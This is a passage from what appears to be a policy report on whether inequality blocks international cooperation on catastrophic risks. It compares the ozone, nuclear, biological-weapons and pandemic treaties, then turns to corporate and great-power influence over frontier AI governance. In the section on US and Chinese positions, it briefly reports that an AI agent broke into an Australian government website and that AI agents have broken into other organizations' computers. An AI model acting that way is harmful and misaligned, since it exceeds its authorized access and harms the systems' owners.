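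A better survey could offer a specific bargain, such as doubling everyone's income within ten years at a stated chance of a disaster that kills a tenth of humanity. Pollsters could randomly vary that chance between respondents and compare the highest risk that people in Kenya and Canada accept. They would need to word the question carefully, because people often give similar answers to a 1% risk and a 5% risk. They would also need to ask whether respondents believe the extra income would reach them, since a Kenyan who expects most of it to go to California has little reason to accept the risk.

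## What earlier treaties show: ozone, nuclear technology and pathogens

Since the 1960s, diplomats have asked the governments of poorer states to give up nuclear weapons, biological weapons and ozone-depleting chemicals, and to hand over samples of dangerous viruses. In return, richer states have offered money, technology, vaccines or a promise to disarm. Every country has joined the Montreal Protocol on ozone-depleting chemicals, but the WHO Pandemic Agreement, which covers the sharing of virus samples, is not yet open for signature.

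### Why India and China stayed out of the ozone treaty

Chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs) are cheap, non-flammable gases that manufacturers once used in refrigerators, air conditioners, spray cans and foam. They drift up to the stratosphere and destroy the ozone that blocks most of the sun's ultraviolet light. Under the Montreal Protocol of 1987, richer states agreed to halve their use of CFCs by the end of the 1990s. Developing countries that used less than 0.3 kg per person a year could wait ten years before making the same cuts.

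Some poorer states joined quickly. Mexico was the first country to ratify, and Egypt, Kenya and Nigeria followed within months, but India and China stayed out. Industrial countries had released most of the CFCs already in the air, while few Indian or Chinese families owned a refrigerator. Both governments expected millions of families to buy their first one soon, and both countries had factories that made CFCs. They feared having to buy expensive substitutes from Western chemical companies. The ten-year delay only postponed that cost, and nobody had offered to pay it.

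China and India could have ruined the treaty by staying out, and few poorer states have ever had as much power over a shared danger. They had about 1.9 billion people between them. If their use had grown to 0.3 kg per person, they would have consumed about 570,000 tonnes a year, which is more than half of what the whole world used in 1986 and enough to cancel the cuts in richer states.

### The fund that brought them in

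Governments amended the Montreal Protocol in London in June 1990. Richer states agreed to stop using CFCs altogether by 2000, and developing countries by 2010. Richer states also agreed to pay into a new Multilateral Fund, which covers the extra cost of switching, such as new machinery for a refrigerator factory. The fund's budget for the first three years was $160 million, with another $80 million promised if China and India joined the protocol. China joined in 1991 and India in 1992.

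The extra $80 million was a side payment conditional on joining, like the one that leaves both parties better off in Sloev and Lianos's model. Developing countries also gained power over the money. They hold half the seats on the fund's executive committee, and any vote needs a majority of both the developing and the developed countries on it. The treaty also links developing countries' compliance to the arrival of the money and technology, so donors who defaulted would have trouble holding them to the deadlines.

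The fund cost richer states little. The US Environmental Protection Agency estimated in the late 1980s that the 1987 treaty would cost the United States $21 billion and bring it $3.6 trillion in benefits, mostly by preventing deaths from skin cancer. These benefits would have been $1.4 trillion even if no other country had acted. But the administration of George H. W. Bush at first refused to put new money into the fund, partly because it feared that poorer states would demand the same for climate change. It agreed shortly before the London meeting, on the understanding that the fund would set no precedent.

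Richer states mostly kept their promise. They have paid well over $4 billion into the fund, which granted $150 million to China and $82 million to India to close their CFC plants. Both countries stopped nearly all production before the 2010 deadline. Technology was harder to get. According to the economist Jayashree Watal, when Indian firms tried to license HFC-134a, a leading substitute, one Western owner asked for $25 million, which the Indian side thought was several times too much.

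Countries have now phased out 99.5% of ozone-depleting substances, according to the UN's Ozone Secretariat, and the ozone layer is recovering. But compliance has not been perfect. In 2018, scientists reported that emissions of one CFC were rising again, and they later traced much of the increase to eastern China. Emissions fell after the Chinese government acted against illegal producers. Russia missed the 1996 deadline that industrial countries had set themselves. Its economy had collapsed and it did not qualify for the fund, but it closed its plants in 2000 with money from other donors.

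### What made ozone easy

Few companies made CFCs, and the American firm DuPont made about a quarter of the world's supply. DuPont and its main rivals expected to sell the substitutes, so they had less to lose from a ban than most regulated industries do. Some users saved money, such as electronics firms that found they could clean circuit boards with water instead.

States that stayed out also risked losing trade. Members agreed to stop trading CFCs with non-members and to stop importing from them refrigerators and air conditioners that contained CFCs. South Korea, which exported such goods, joined in 1992. The fund's own effect is hard to measure because, between 1987 and 1992, richer states offered China and India money while the trade restrictions began to take effect, the science became firmer and substitutes reached the market.

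The 2016 Kigali Amendment to the treaty gives some idea of the value of the fund's record. Governments agreed to cut hydrofluorocarbons (HFCs), which had replaced CFCs and do not harm the ozone layer but warm the climate. Developing countries again got more time to comply and support from the fund. By November 2026, 176 of the Montreal Protocol's 198 parties had ratified the amendment, according to allAfrica's *Kigali Amendment Ratification Nears 90%*. The other 22 include wealthy Monaco and Qatar, so poverty is not the only reason for delay. Several of the poorer ones, such as Sudan, Myanmar and Yemen, have been at war.

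The Ozone Secretariat's *The Kigali Amendment* (2026) reports that almost all parties have met their first targets and that developing countries' use of HFCs began to fall in 2023. Despite the distrust Parks and Roberts found over climate change, many of the same governments accepted binding climate rules under a treaty through which they had already received money. It must also have helped that replacing a refrigerant costs far less than replacing coal.

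Richer states have recently become less generous. A panel of experts estimated that the fund would need $1.23–1.69 billion for 2027–2029, according to allAfrica's *Kigali Amendment Faces Crucial Test As Countries Negotiate Funding* (2026). In Kigali in November 2026, governments agreed on $695 million, of which $335 million was left over from earlier years. The total is 28% below the record $965 million for 2024–2026 reported in KT Press' *Kigali Climate Protocol Faces $1.7 Billion Funding Challenge and Unexplained Industrial Emissions* (2026). After inflation, the $360 million in new money is worth less than the fund's first three-year budget.

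Many delegates said the total did not match their needs, according to EcoPortal's Spanish-language report *Las Partes aprobaron una reposición de 695 millones de dólares* (2026). The Ozone Secretariat calls the total adequate. The fund's large unspent balance suggests that it has lately received money faster than it could spend it, so the cut may do less damage than the gap implies.

At the Kigali meeting, African governments asked for stricter enforcement as well as money. The African Group proposed stronger licensing, tools against illegal trade and training for customs officers, according to KBC's *Civil society calls for increased funding to implement Kigali Amendment*. Delegates could not agree on such measures and postponed them until the following year.

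### The exchange in the Non-Proliferation Treaty

The Treaty on the Non-Proliferation of Nuclear Weapons (NPT), which opened for signature in 1968, divides its members into two classes. China, France, Russia, the United Kingdom and the United States count as nuclear-weapon states because they tested a weapon before 1967. All other members promise never to acquire nuclear weapons, and they accept inspections by the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA).

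Under the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty, states that forgo nuclear weapons get two promises in return. Article IV recognizes every member's right to peaceful nuclear technology and calls for the fullest possible exchange of it. Article VI commits members to negotiate in good faith toward nuclear disarmament, but sets no deadline.

Many poorer states feared that the treaty would make the five countries' privilege permanent, and that inspections and export rules would keep everyone else from a technology they expected to need for electricity. Nearly all of them joined anyway. The treaty has 191 parties, counting North Korea, which announced its withdrawal in 2003. Only India, Israel, Pakistan and South Sudan have never joined, according to the Arms Control Association's *The Nuclear Nonproliferation Treaty (NPT) at a Glance*.

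India complained of unequal treatment more loudly than most. The Indian diplomat M. A. Husain called an American plan to sell other countries peaceful nuclear explosions as a service "atomic apartheid". *NPT@50*, an issue brief from the Indian defense institute IDSA, draws on secret government papers from April 1968 that reveal other motives. India had decided to refuse the treaty before the United States and the Soviet Union presented their final joint draft. Husain advised against proposing amendments, because India might then have to accept an improved treaty. He also advised against saying much about China's bomb, partly because the great powers might respond by offering India protection.

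Husain privately found India's objection that the treaty left existing arsenals alone hard to defend, but he recommended repeating it to justify the refusal. A committee of senior officials suggested that India vote for stronger disarmament clauses and then say they did not go far enough. Instructions for India's UN delegate mentioned keeping the option of nuclear weapons open. India abstained when the General Assembly endorsed the treaty by 95 votes to 4.

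A government can therefore use a complaint about inequality to cover another motive, so its speeches are weak evidence of why it refuses. But India's complaint was true. The treaty recognized China's arsenal because China had tested a bomb in 1964, while India would have had to give up nuclear weapons forever. This inequality was in military status, so payments from a fund would not have removed it.

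### How far richer states kept the nuclear promises

Poorer members have received some of the technology they hoped for. The IAEA helps them use radiation to treat cancer, breed crops and control insects. Few have nuclear power, and Africa's only working nuclear power station is in South Africa. A large part of the reason is that a reactor costs billions of dollars.

In 1974, India exploded a nuclear device made with plutonium from a research reactor that Canada had supplied for peaceful purposes. Supplier countries then formed what became the Nuclear Suppliers Group, whose members restrict exports of sensitive equipment. The machines that enrich uranium for a power station can also enrich it for a bomb, so suppliers cannot share everything that poorer states want without helping weapons to spread. The ozone treaty did not have this problem, because countries no longer needed CFCs once they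 had substitutes for refrigeration.

In May 2026, Indonesia spoke for the treaty's members in the Non-Aligned Movement, a group of about 120 mostly poorer states. It complained of "undue restrictions" on exports to developing countries and said nobody should use nuclear safety and security measures as a pretext for denying them technology (Non-Aligned Movement, *Statement by The Delegation of the Republic of Indonesia*, 2026). This is almost exactly the suspicion in the claim's second link, but the governments that voice it have belonged to the treaty for decades.

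The group also objected that some states outside the treaty had obtained nuclear technology from nuclear-weapon states. It named no country, but India is a well-known example of a state that benefited from staying out. In 2008, the suppliers exempted India from their general ban on nuclear trade with countries that do not accept full inspections. Poorer states that had joined could reasonably wonder what they had gained from their restraint.

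The disarmament promise has a mixed record too. The number of nuclear warheads worldwide fell from about 70,000 in the mid-1980s to 12,241 in January 2025, according to Geo News' *UN nuclear nonproliferation talks fail after four weeks of negotiations* (2026). But several countries are now modernizing or enlarging their arsenals, and the last treaty limiting American and Russian nuclear weapons expired in February 2026.

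Disappointment over disarmament has made stricter rules harder to agree on. Since 1997, the IAEA has offered a voluntary agreement that gives inspectors wider access. Brazil has not signed it and has said it will accept no further restrictions until the nuclear-armed states make progress on disarmament. Brazil joined the treaty despite its distrust, but that distrust has left inspectors with less access there.

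### The 2026 Review Conference

Members review the NPT every five years and adopt a final document only by consensus. The conference in New York ended on 22 May 2026 without one, as those of 2015 and 2022 had. *2026 NPT Review Conference Stymied by Disputes* (Flatoff and Kimball, 2026) traces the failure mainly to a sentence that said Iran could never seek, develop or acquire nuclear weapons. The United States insisted on keeping the sentence. Iran rejected it and complained about the removal of a passage in an earlier draft that condemned American and Israeli attacks on its inspected nuclear sites. The conference's president, Do Hung Viet of Vietnam, did not put the text forward because there was no consensus.

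Iran is a poorer state, and its long dispute with Western governments is partly about whether Article IV gives it a right to enrich uranium. But the sentence it rejected largely repeated what it had promised when it joined the treaty in 1970. Iran seems to have objected to being singled out after an attack, rather than to the cost of a safety rule.

Richer and more powerful states removed much else from the text. The five recognized nuclear-weapon states worked together to remove specific commitments to shrink their arsenals or rely on them less. The United Nations' *Review Conference Ends without Consensus Outcome amid Rising Nuclear Risks* (2026) reports that criticism of nuclear modernization and references to human control over nuclear weapons were also removed. Russia pushed to delete a passage on North Korea's weapons, according to Chatham House's *Global cooperation on nuclear disarmament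 looks even further away* (2026). Delegates then tried to save at least a decision on better reviews, but Russia, China and Iran blocked that too.

Many poorer states were willing to accept a weak document. Ireland, also speaking for Brazil, Egypt, Mexico, New Zealand and South Africa, said afterward that many states without nuclear weapons had shown considerable flexibility and that the nuclear-weapon states should have shown more.

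The earlier failures had little to do with development either. Goodman (2026) notes in *The 11th NPT Review Conference ends with a whimper* that each of the last three conferences deadlocked over a single regional issue. Russia objected in 2022 to references to the Ukrainian nuclear plant it had occupied, and the United States objected in 2015 to a plan for talks on a Middle Eastern zone free of weapons of mass destruction.

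The Middle Eastern dispute is about a promise made in 1995. The treaty originally ran for 25 years, so its members met that year to decide whether to extend it. IDSA's *NPT Review Conference 2026* calls that conference a watershed. States without nuclear weapons agreed to extend the treaty indefinitely, partly in return for a resolution calling for a Middle Eastern zone. The zone still does not exist, and these states can no longer threaten to let the treaty expire.

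The treaty remains in force despite the failed conferences, and it has probably worked better than its founders feared. In 1963, President John F. Kennedy warned that 15 or 20 countries might have nuclear weapons by 1975, but only nine have them today. The treaty may be only part of the reason. Many countries did not want a bomb, and others relied on an ally's weapons or feared American or Soviet pressure.

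### Verification and technology in the Biological Weapons Convention

The Biological Weapons Convention, which entered into force in 1975, bans the development, production and stockpiling of biological weapons. Unlike the NPT, it applies the same ban to every member. It has nearly 190 members but no inspectors, and its permanent secretariat has only a handful of staff. The Soviet Union, one of the treaty's three official sponsors, secretly ran an enormous biological weapons program for years after joining.

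Article X of the Biological Weapons Convention gives members a right to the fullest possible exchange of equipment, materials and knowledge for peaceful biology. It also requires them to carry out the treaty without holding back one another's economic development. But it specifies no amount of money and creates no fund. Poorer states feared losing access to the fermenters, cultures and know-how they needed to make vaccines. Since 1985, the Australia Group, made up mostly of richer states, has coordinated export controls on such goods. Its members say the controls keep weapons from spreading, but India, Iran, Pakistan and others long argued that they violate Article X.

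From 1995 to 2001, governments negotiated an agreement to check whether members were obeying the ban on biological weapons. Companies and laboratories would have had to declare certain work and accept visits. Many poorer states wanted the agreement to include stronger rules on sharing technology, while Western states refused to give up their export controls. This dispute slowed the talks but did not end them. In July 2001, the United States rejected the whole draft, saying that inspections would not catch cheats and would expose trade secrets and research on biological defense.

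Governments tried again in 2022, setting up a working group on verification, technology sharing and other subjects. In December 2024, they came close to agreeing on new bodies for cooperation and for reviewing science, but the deal failed, reportedly because Russia objected. In September 2025, President Donald Trump told the UN General Assembly that the United States would lead an effort to enforce the convention using AI, though the country had earlier rejected the most developed enforcement plan. The working group still had no agreement at the end of that year.

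Under a consensus rule, each side can block what the other wants. States seeking technology have no reason to accept inspections before they get a deal on Article X of the Biological Weapons Convention, and the states that want those inspections will not give up their export controls in return for a promise to comply. A fund like the one for ozone could in theory break the deadlock, but money would not satisfy a government that wants the restricted equipment itself.

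India criticized the Australia Group for decades but joined in 2018, by which time it had a large biotechnology industry of its own.

### Virus samples in return for vaccines

Richer states need virus samples from poorer ones, because many outbreaks begin in poorer countries and vaccine makers want a sample of a new virus, or at least its genetic sequence, within days. In 2007, Indonesia announced that it had stopped sharing samples of a deadly bird flu after an Australian company used an Indonesian strain to develop a vaccine that Indonesia expected it could not afford.

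This is the clearest case in which inequality directly interrupted protection against a catastrophe. Indonesia withheld the samples because it expected others to benefit from them, even though the disease was killing its own people. Four years later, the member states of the World Health Organization (WHO) adopted a framework under which flu vaccine makers sign contracts with the WHO. Through these contracts, the WHO expects to receive about a tenth of the makers' production in a pandemic.

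No such contracts covered COVID-19 vaccines, and richer states bought most of the early doses. COVAX, the international program for sharing vaccines, aimed to supply two billion doses by the end of 2021 but delivered fewer than half. By then, fewer than one in ten people in low-income countries had received a dose. When South Africa promptly reported the Omicron variant in November 2021, richer countries banned flights from southern Africa.

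Governments adopted the WHO Pandemic Agreement in May 2025, partly to repair this damage. In the committee vote, 124 countries were in favor, none were against, and 11 abstained, seven of them high-income. The United States was leaving the WHO and took no part.

The agreement includes a plan for Pathogen Access and Benefit-Sharing (PABS), in which countries quickly share pathogen samples and genetic sequences, and manufacturers share the products they make from them. In a pandemic, participating manufacturers would aim to give the WHO rapid access to 20% of their vaccines, treatments and tests as they produce them. They would donate at least 10% of their production, and the WHO could buy the rest of the 20% at affordable prices.

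African and other developing countries had pressed for a fixed share and binding contracts, while European governments with large drug industries wanted more flexibility. Even the full 20% would be modest, since poorer states have more than four fifths of the world's people, or nearly half excluding China and India, which make vaccines on a huge scale.

Governments left the details to an annex, and no country can sign or ratify the agreement until governments finish that annex (Africa Global Village, *WHO Member States agree to extend negotiations*, 2026). They missed their first deadline in May 2026. After the talks in July, Hindustan Times' *No consensus among WHO member states on pathogen Access and Benefit Sharing* reported that developed countries wanted to let researchers and companies download genetic sequences anonymously. Poorer states would then be unable to tell which company had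 used a sequence and owed them vaccines.

Defenders of open access argue that registration and contracts would slow scientists down in an emergency, and that companies might avoid any virus that came with obligations. That concern is serious, because delay leads to deaths in every country. But anonymous access is also risky, since a skilled person could use a sequence to make the virus. Registering users would help both to share vaccines fairly and to investigate misuse.

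A government has to share virus samples immediately, but vaccines come months later, when every rich country wants them too. That government is in the same position as the poor party in the side-payment example, which had to commit before receiving the transfer. After COVID-19, few African governments could be confident of getting the vaccines, so it makes sense for them to demand enforceable contracts.

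The talks are deadlocked even though delegates take them seriously. *WHO Member States proceed carefully with PABS negotiations* (Ramakrishnan, 2026) describes the September round. It was written for Third World Network, an advocacy group that generally supports developing countries' demands. Delegates worked through the definition of a pathogen with pandemic potential, the network of laboratories that would handle samples and the databases that would hold sequences. Some thought it better to take their time because the stakes were so high. Delay is also risky, since a pandemic could begin before anyone has ratified the agreement.

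The French diplomat Anne-Claire Amprou, who had co-chaired the negotiations on the main agreement, joined the leadership of the annex talks at the start of November (Cullinan, 2026, *Seasoned French Diplomat Returns To Lead Pandemic Annex Talks*). The latest round ended on 13 November without a final text. Governments now aim to finish the annex in time for the World Health Assembly in May 2027 (WHO, 2026, *Member States reiterate commitment to finalize Pandemic Agreement PABS Annex*). Sixty countries must then ratify the agreement before it takes effect.

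### Payments, promises and producers

| Agreement | What poorer states feared | What richer states offered | Did poorer states join? | Did richer states deliver? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Montreal Protocol | Paying for expensive substitutes | More time and a fund | Some at once, all by 2009 | Mostly |
| Non-Proliferation Treaty | Permanent inferiority, loss of nuclear technology | Peaceful technology and disarmament talks | Nearly all | Partly |
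| Biological Weapons Convention | Export controls on biotechnology | Scientific exchange, with no fixed sum | Nearly all | Very little |
| Pandemic Agreement | Sharing viruses without getting vaccines | A share of production | Not yet open for signature | Not yet due |

The best evidence that side payments work is that China and India refused to join the ozone treaty in 1987, then joined within two years of being offered a fund. But nearly all poorer states joined the nuclear and biological treaties without comparable payments. Those treaties required most of them to give up weapons they did not have and could not easily make. Payment seems to matter more when a country must give up something it already uses or hand over something valuable. If so, poorer states might want compensation for accepting a ban on free AI models.

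The purpose of a payment also matters. Unlike the proposed Global Fund for AI, the Multilateral Fund pays for the exact change a treaty requires, and donors promised it more money if China and India joined that treaty.

Whether states keep their promises to poorer ones seems to affect the next agreement more than the current one. Broken promises did not drive poorer states out of the NPT, but Brazil gives the lack of disarmament as its reason for refusing tighter inspections. The demand for enforceable contracts on virus samples came after the failure to share COVID-19 vaccines. Under the ozone treaty, donors had paid poorer countries for 25 years before asking them to cut HFCs, and most agreed.

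Treaties are also easier to enforce when there are few producers. A few companies made CFCs and a few countries supply nuclear equipment, so inspectors and customs officers know where to look. Biology is much harder to police because thousands of laboratories could misuse it. But having few producers does not guarantee cooperation. Only nine states have nuclear weapons, and the five that the Non-Proliferation Treaty recognizes worked together to weaken the disarmament text in 2026. CFC makers accepted limits because they could sell other products, whereas frontier AI companies have no obvious substitute for more capable models.

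These cases cannot show which explanation is right. The ozone treaty had a generous fund, donors who mostly paid, few producers, available substitutes and trade penalties, so its success fits every explanation. It is also famous because it succeeded, and researchers study less successful treaties less.

The evidence from other treaties is also mixed. Richer states promised poorer ones $100 billion a year for climate change by 2020 but reached that sum two years late, and the money did not end the distrust. The Chemical Weapons Convention, in force since 1997, has no large fund for poorer states, yet it has 193 parties and hundreds of staff who carry out or support inspections. It restricts trade with outsiders, as the ozone treaty does, and requires every member, including the United States, to destroy its chemical weapons. The United States finished doing so in 2023. For some dangerous technologies,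 equal rules may persuade poorer states as effectively as money does.

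## Whether very rich persons, firms and states are the larger obstacle

Powerful states did more than poor ones to stop or weaken agreements in 2026. Russia blocked negotiations on autonomous weapons, and the five recognized nuclear powers worked together to remove disarmament commitments from a treaty review. Some critics therefore accept that inequality obstructs cooperation, but think it does so more because the rich use their power to protect what they have than because of anything the poor neglect.

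### Oxfam's argument

Oxfam's *Multilateralism in an Era of Global Oligarchy* (2024) is the fullest statement of this view. The richest 1% of people own nearly 43% of the world's financial assets, and about a third of the 50 largest public companies have a billionaire as chief executive or a principal shareholder. Oxfam argues that these companies lobby governments, pay for political campaigns and threaten to invest elsewhere. The governments of rich countries then defend the companies' interests in international talks, where poorer states have less influence. The resulting rules make the owners richer, which gives them more power over the next set of rules.

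This could happen even if every country had the same average income, because it depends on inequality among people and firms. So it avoids one problem with the original claim, that the gap between countries narrowed while trust at the UN fell. The largest fortunes did grow over that time. Oxfam cites an estimate that the wealth of the 3,000 or so richest households rose from 3% of world GDP in 1987 to 13%. But governments agreed on the ozone treaty, the chemical weapons ban and the biosafety protocol while those fortunes were growing.

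Oxfam's best evidence comes from corporate tax. In October 2021, about 140 countries and territories agreed on a minimum tax rate of 15%, although a UN panel had recommended 20–30%. Half of African countries took no part in the talks. Oxfam cites a study of comments that outside groups sent to the OECD while it was drafting earlier tax standards. The study found that specific proposals from business groups had more influence than those from civil society. Few lobbying studies can trace influence on a text this directly. Still, companies only weakened the 2021 deal and did not prevent it.

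The evidence on COVID-19 vaccines is less clear. In 2020, India and South Africa proposed that members of the World Trade Organization suspend patents and similar protections on COVID-19 products. Drug companies opposed this, and according to a press investigation that Oxfam cites, some threatened to withdraw investment from Belgium and Indonesia if those countries supported the proposal. Members agreed to a much narrower waiver in June 2022, after demand for vaccines had fallen. Oxfam also cites an estimate that fairer sharing of vaccines would have prevented up to 1.3 million deaths by the end of 2021. That estimate is for sharing doses, however, and a patent waiver alone would not have given factories the know-how to make them.

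The amount of lobbying also does not predict which governments resisted a waiver for vaccines. Drug companies and their associations spent more than $360 million on lobbying in the United States in 2021 and €15 million in the EU. Yet the American government backed a waiver that May, while the EU continued to oppose one.

Oxfam's third case, debt, connects its argument to the original claim because creditors' actions contribute to the shortage of money that makes other needs more urgent in poorer states. Private lenders hold more than half of the foreign debt of low- and middle-income countries, and only one of them joined the G20's suspension of debt payments during the pandemic.

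Some of Oxfam's other figures prove little. It calculates that the 50 largest American public companies received over $4,000 in federal loans, guarantees and bailouts for every dollar they spent on lobbying between 2008 and 2014. Those years include the financial crisis, when the government would have rescued large banks even without lobbying. Oxfam also notes that more than 500 fossil fuel lobbyists attended the 2021 climate talks, but that doesn't show what they changed.

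None of Oxfam's cases involves AI or nuclear weapons. The closest is the WHO Pandemic Agreement. Oxfam reports that drug companies have opposed proposals to share treatments more fairly, including treatments developed with pathogen data from poorer states. The same issue has since held up the agreement's annex.

### Trust and democracy

A preprint, *Inequality’s contribution to global catastrophic risk*, proposes a broader explanation that does not depend on lobbying. Jehn (2026), who announced the preprint, describes two pathways. In one, inequality erodes trust and people share less information, so they find it harder to act together. In the other, inequality damages democracies, which according to the preprint put the most resources and foresight into preventing catastrophes. Its evidence includes much lower disaster death tolls in democracies, especially those with low inequality.

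Wealth could explain part of that difference, since many of the most equal democracies are also rich and have good hospitals and solid buildings. Trust among neighbors after an earthquake is also very different from trust among governments negotiating a treaty. On AI, the pathway through democracy fits the leading powers badly, since the United States is a democracy and rejects global rules, while China asks for them and is not a democracy. Jehn could answer that inequality works more slowly, by making voters more likely to elect leaders who are hostile to international institutions. That is plausible but would need its own evidence.

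Schmidt and Juijn are more cautious in *Inequality and the Long Term Future*, finding a good case that reducing inequality would help in the short and medium term but calling their argument about existential risk somewhat speculative. Luke Kemp, who studies societal collapse, is much bolder. *Cursed by inequality*, the Fairness Foundation's summary of an event with him, attributes every major collapse to rising inequality that weakened society, and blames elites for blocking reform. A fair test would also have to count the societies where inequality rose without a collapse.

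### Who controls frontier AI

Costa Rica's minister pointed out at the Geneva conference that American and Chinese companies control most of the computing power for AI. Two coalitions of civil society groups from poorer countries had already made the same complaint and called for a publicly owned international computing facility, according to CADE's *The Global Digital Justice Forum and the Global South Alliance*. They also wanted a global moratorium on selling or using AI systems that seriously threaten human rights, including autonomous weapons.

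A few people have the final say at some of these companies. Special classes of shares give Mark Zuckerberg a majority of the votes at Meta, and together give Larry Page and Sergey Brin a majority at Google's parent company. Elon Musk controls the company that develops the Grok models.

Companies also have far more money than the people who are supposed to supervise them, as these figures from Chatham House show.

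| Spending | Amount |
|---|---|
| Capital spending by the largest cloud companies, 2026 (estimate) | $527 billion |
| Private AI investment in the United States | $110 billion |
| AI investment in China, 2025 (forecast) | $98 billion |
| Enforcing and implementing the EU's AI Act | €1 billion |
| Britain's AI Safety Institute, first two years | £100 million |
| Digital industry's lobbying in Brussels, 2025 | $175 million |

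The lobbying figure had risen by more than half in four years, though it covers every digital subject, not just AI. It is also tiny compared with what the companies invest. A firm that expects a rule to delay a data center worth billions can easily afford to lobby against the rule.

It is harder to show that the lobbying changed any rules. In 2023, France and Germany pushed to weaken the AI Act's requirements for foundation models, the large general-purpose models on which other products depend. They wanted to protect young companies such as France's Mistral, which had lobbied against the requirements. Chatham House considers their effort a success, but the final law still requires developers of the most capable models to test them and report serious incidents.

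Although neither country was poor, France and Germany behaved much as poorer states would under the original claim. Their reason was competitiveness. They had fallen behind in an important technology and feared that safety rules would keep them behind.

Google, Meta and OpenAI opposed a 2024 California bill that would have required developers of the most expensive models to guard against catastrophic harm. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it, saying it chose which models to cover by their size and ignored how people used them. A year later he signed a lighter law that requires large developers to publish their safety plans. The companies may have influenced both decisions, but Newsom also heard from academics and members of Congress who disliked the first bill.

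These cases support Oxfam's argument as it applies to national and regional rules. There has been no draft treaty on frontier AI for companies to weaken, so any influence they have on international rules must come through their governments' general positions.

### What the United States and China want

Those positions were voiced on 23 September 2026, at the Security Council meeting on frontier AI that France convened. The Center on International Cooperation reports that Michael Kratsios, who heads the White House's science and technology office, warned that dialogue "cannot be allowed to drift toward global governance". He said rapid progress was no reason to pause development, and that each country should regulate AI for its own people. According to The Indian Express' *AI leaders warn UN of security risks as systems grow more powerful*, he also argued that nobody can govern a technology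 they do not understand, so the UN should help countries build their own expertise.

This argument has some merit, because national laws can come faster than a treaty and voters can remove the people who wrote them. But these laws don't protect a country from companies in other countries. On the day Kratsios spoke, Australia's prime minister disclosed that an AI agent developed by OpenAI had broken into an Australian government website in June.

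China's ambassador, Fu Cong, took nearly the opposite position. He called AI a shared asset that should not become a game for rich countries and rich people. 东南网's *中方呼吁推动人工智能向上向善、造福人类* (2026), a Chinese report of his speech, gives his proposals:

- The UN should be the main channel for governing AI, and developing countries should have more say.
- Governments should coordinate their rules and technical standards, and soon agree on a global framework.
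- Every country should be free to choose whose AI it uses, and states should encourage open-source development.
- People should always make the final decision when armed forces use AI.

He also invited more countries to join the World AI Cooperation Organization, an intergovernmental body that China has set up in Shanghai.

Much of this matches what the G77 asks for, and much of it also suits Chinese companies, which offer free models and face American export controls. Fu did not propose a limit on how capable models may become. Chatham House thinks China could not accept inspections that gave outsiders access to its models' parameters and training methods. If so, an enforceable treaty would face a serious obstacle even if the United States changed its position.

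The meeting ended without an agreement or a common limit on the pace of development, according to RMF24's Polish report *Bez porozumienia ws. AI na szczycie ONZ*.

Two days later, after a summit in Washington, President Donald Trump and China's president, Xi Jinping, reached a small agreement to set up a channel for communicating about AI incidents and a regular dialogue on risks and benefits. CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel* quotes Trump as saying that the United States would not be "putting on brakes". In October, China's foreign minister, Wang Yi, proposed that the two countries discuss worldwide rules and standards (Global Times' *China's top diplomat calls for China-US joint efforts on AI development, governance* (2026)).

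US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said before the next summit that the two sides also planned to compare how they test advanced models before release, according to UA.News' *Treasury Secretary Bessent announces US-China dialogue on AI*. Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen in November and, by Bessent's account, agreed that humans must always take part in military decisions made with AI. VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI* notes that no written statement from the talks included this promise.

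This arrangement does not limit anything that either country wants to build, but an incident channel could still prevent a dangerous misunderstanding. The two leaders did not need a vote in the General Assembly, so poorer states' priorities could not have delayed them.

### Who pays for research on existential risk

Some critics are suspicious of the research behind the warnings. *Democratising Risk* (Cremer and Kemp, 2021) points out that much of the money for studying existential risk, meaning threats to humanity's survival or long-term future, comes from technology fortunes. The Future of Life Institute began with $10 million from Elon Musk. By December 2021, Open Philanthropy, established by Cari Tuna and the Facebook co-founder Dustin Moskovitz, had granted $196 million for work on potential risks from AI and $99 million for biosecurity and pandemic preparedness. A later version of the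 paper adds that wealthy donors also often hold advisory positions in the field.

Cremer and Kemp object mainly to the moral outlook that they think the field of existential risk and its donors share, which they call the techno-utopian approach. It holds that the future could contain enormous numbers of happy, technologically enhanced beings, and that losing this future would be a catastrophe. Under its original definition of existential risk, humanity could live fairly and sustainably for a billion years and still suffer an existential catastrophe because it had not made major technological progress. Cremer and Kemp doubt that most people would agree, and think it dangerous to let a small and powerful minority decide which risks everyone should take.

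Several of the donors have also invested in building AI, which could support a government's existing suspicion that safety rules are a trick. Musk founded an AI company. Moskovitz was an early investor in Anthropic, as was Jaan Tallinn, who co-founded a center for the study of existential risk at Cambridge. A treaty that required expensive safety tests might protect such investments from cheaper competitors. There is little evidence, though, that concern about this has shaped any government's position. In Geneva, delegates complained about who writes the standards and who owns the computing power.

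The usual reply is that an argument's funding does not determine whether it is true. Cremer and Kemp largely accept this, writing that being unrepresentative does not make a view wrong. But funding matters when people rely on experts' agreement instead of checking the arguments themselves, because donors influence which questions researchers study, and researchers who depend on donors may keep their doubts private. Cremer later wrote that some colleagues had tried to stop her paper with Kemp because they feared it would offend funders. The two published it anyway, while working at institutes that had received support from such donors.

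A government suspicious of what billionaires say about AI can rely on the UN's own scientific panel instead. AI agents have already broken into other organizations' computers, which is reason to worry even for people who don't share a billionaire's vision of the future.

### Would a more equal world agree?

The Cold War, though only a rough comparison, suggests that rivalry between great powers can block some agreements even without the influence of billionaires. The Soviet Union had almost no private fortunes, and wealth in the United States was less concentrated than it is now. Yet the United States had built more than 30,000 nuclear warheads by 1967, while the Soviet Union resisted foreign inspections for decades and secretly broke the ban on biological weapons. The two governments did agree on the Non-Proliferation Treaty and on limits for long-range missiles.

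The United States and the Soviet Union agreed to limit missiles in 1972, once the Soviet Union had roughly caught up in numbers. A country that is well ahead has less reason to accept limits, and Trump gave this reason for not cooperating more closely with China on AI: "When you're leading, you don't open it up to each other." This is inequality in technological power rather than wealth. Soviet citizens were much poorer than Americans in 1972, but that gap did not prevent a deal.

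Oxfam calls great-power tension an "incomplete" explanation rather than a wrong one, and that seems fair. Companies can cite fear of China to argue against regulation, and their owners profit from a race. The two causes are therefore hard to separate in American policy.

But the Security Council meeting is evidence against the companies simply dictating that policy. Sam Altman of OpenAI asked governments for common standards on measuring capabilities and reporting incidents. Dario Amodei of Anthropic wanted a ban on using AI to develop biological weapons, and systems that let states verify what frontier models can do (Xinhua's *UN meeting calls for stronger governance, global cooperation on frontier AI* (2026)). The American government rejected global governance at the same meeting.

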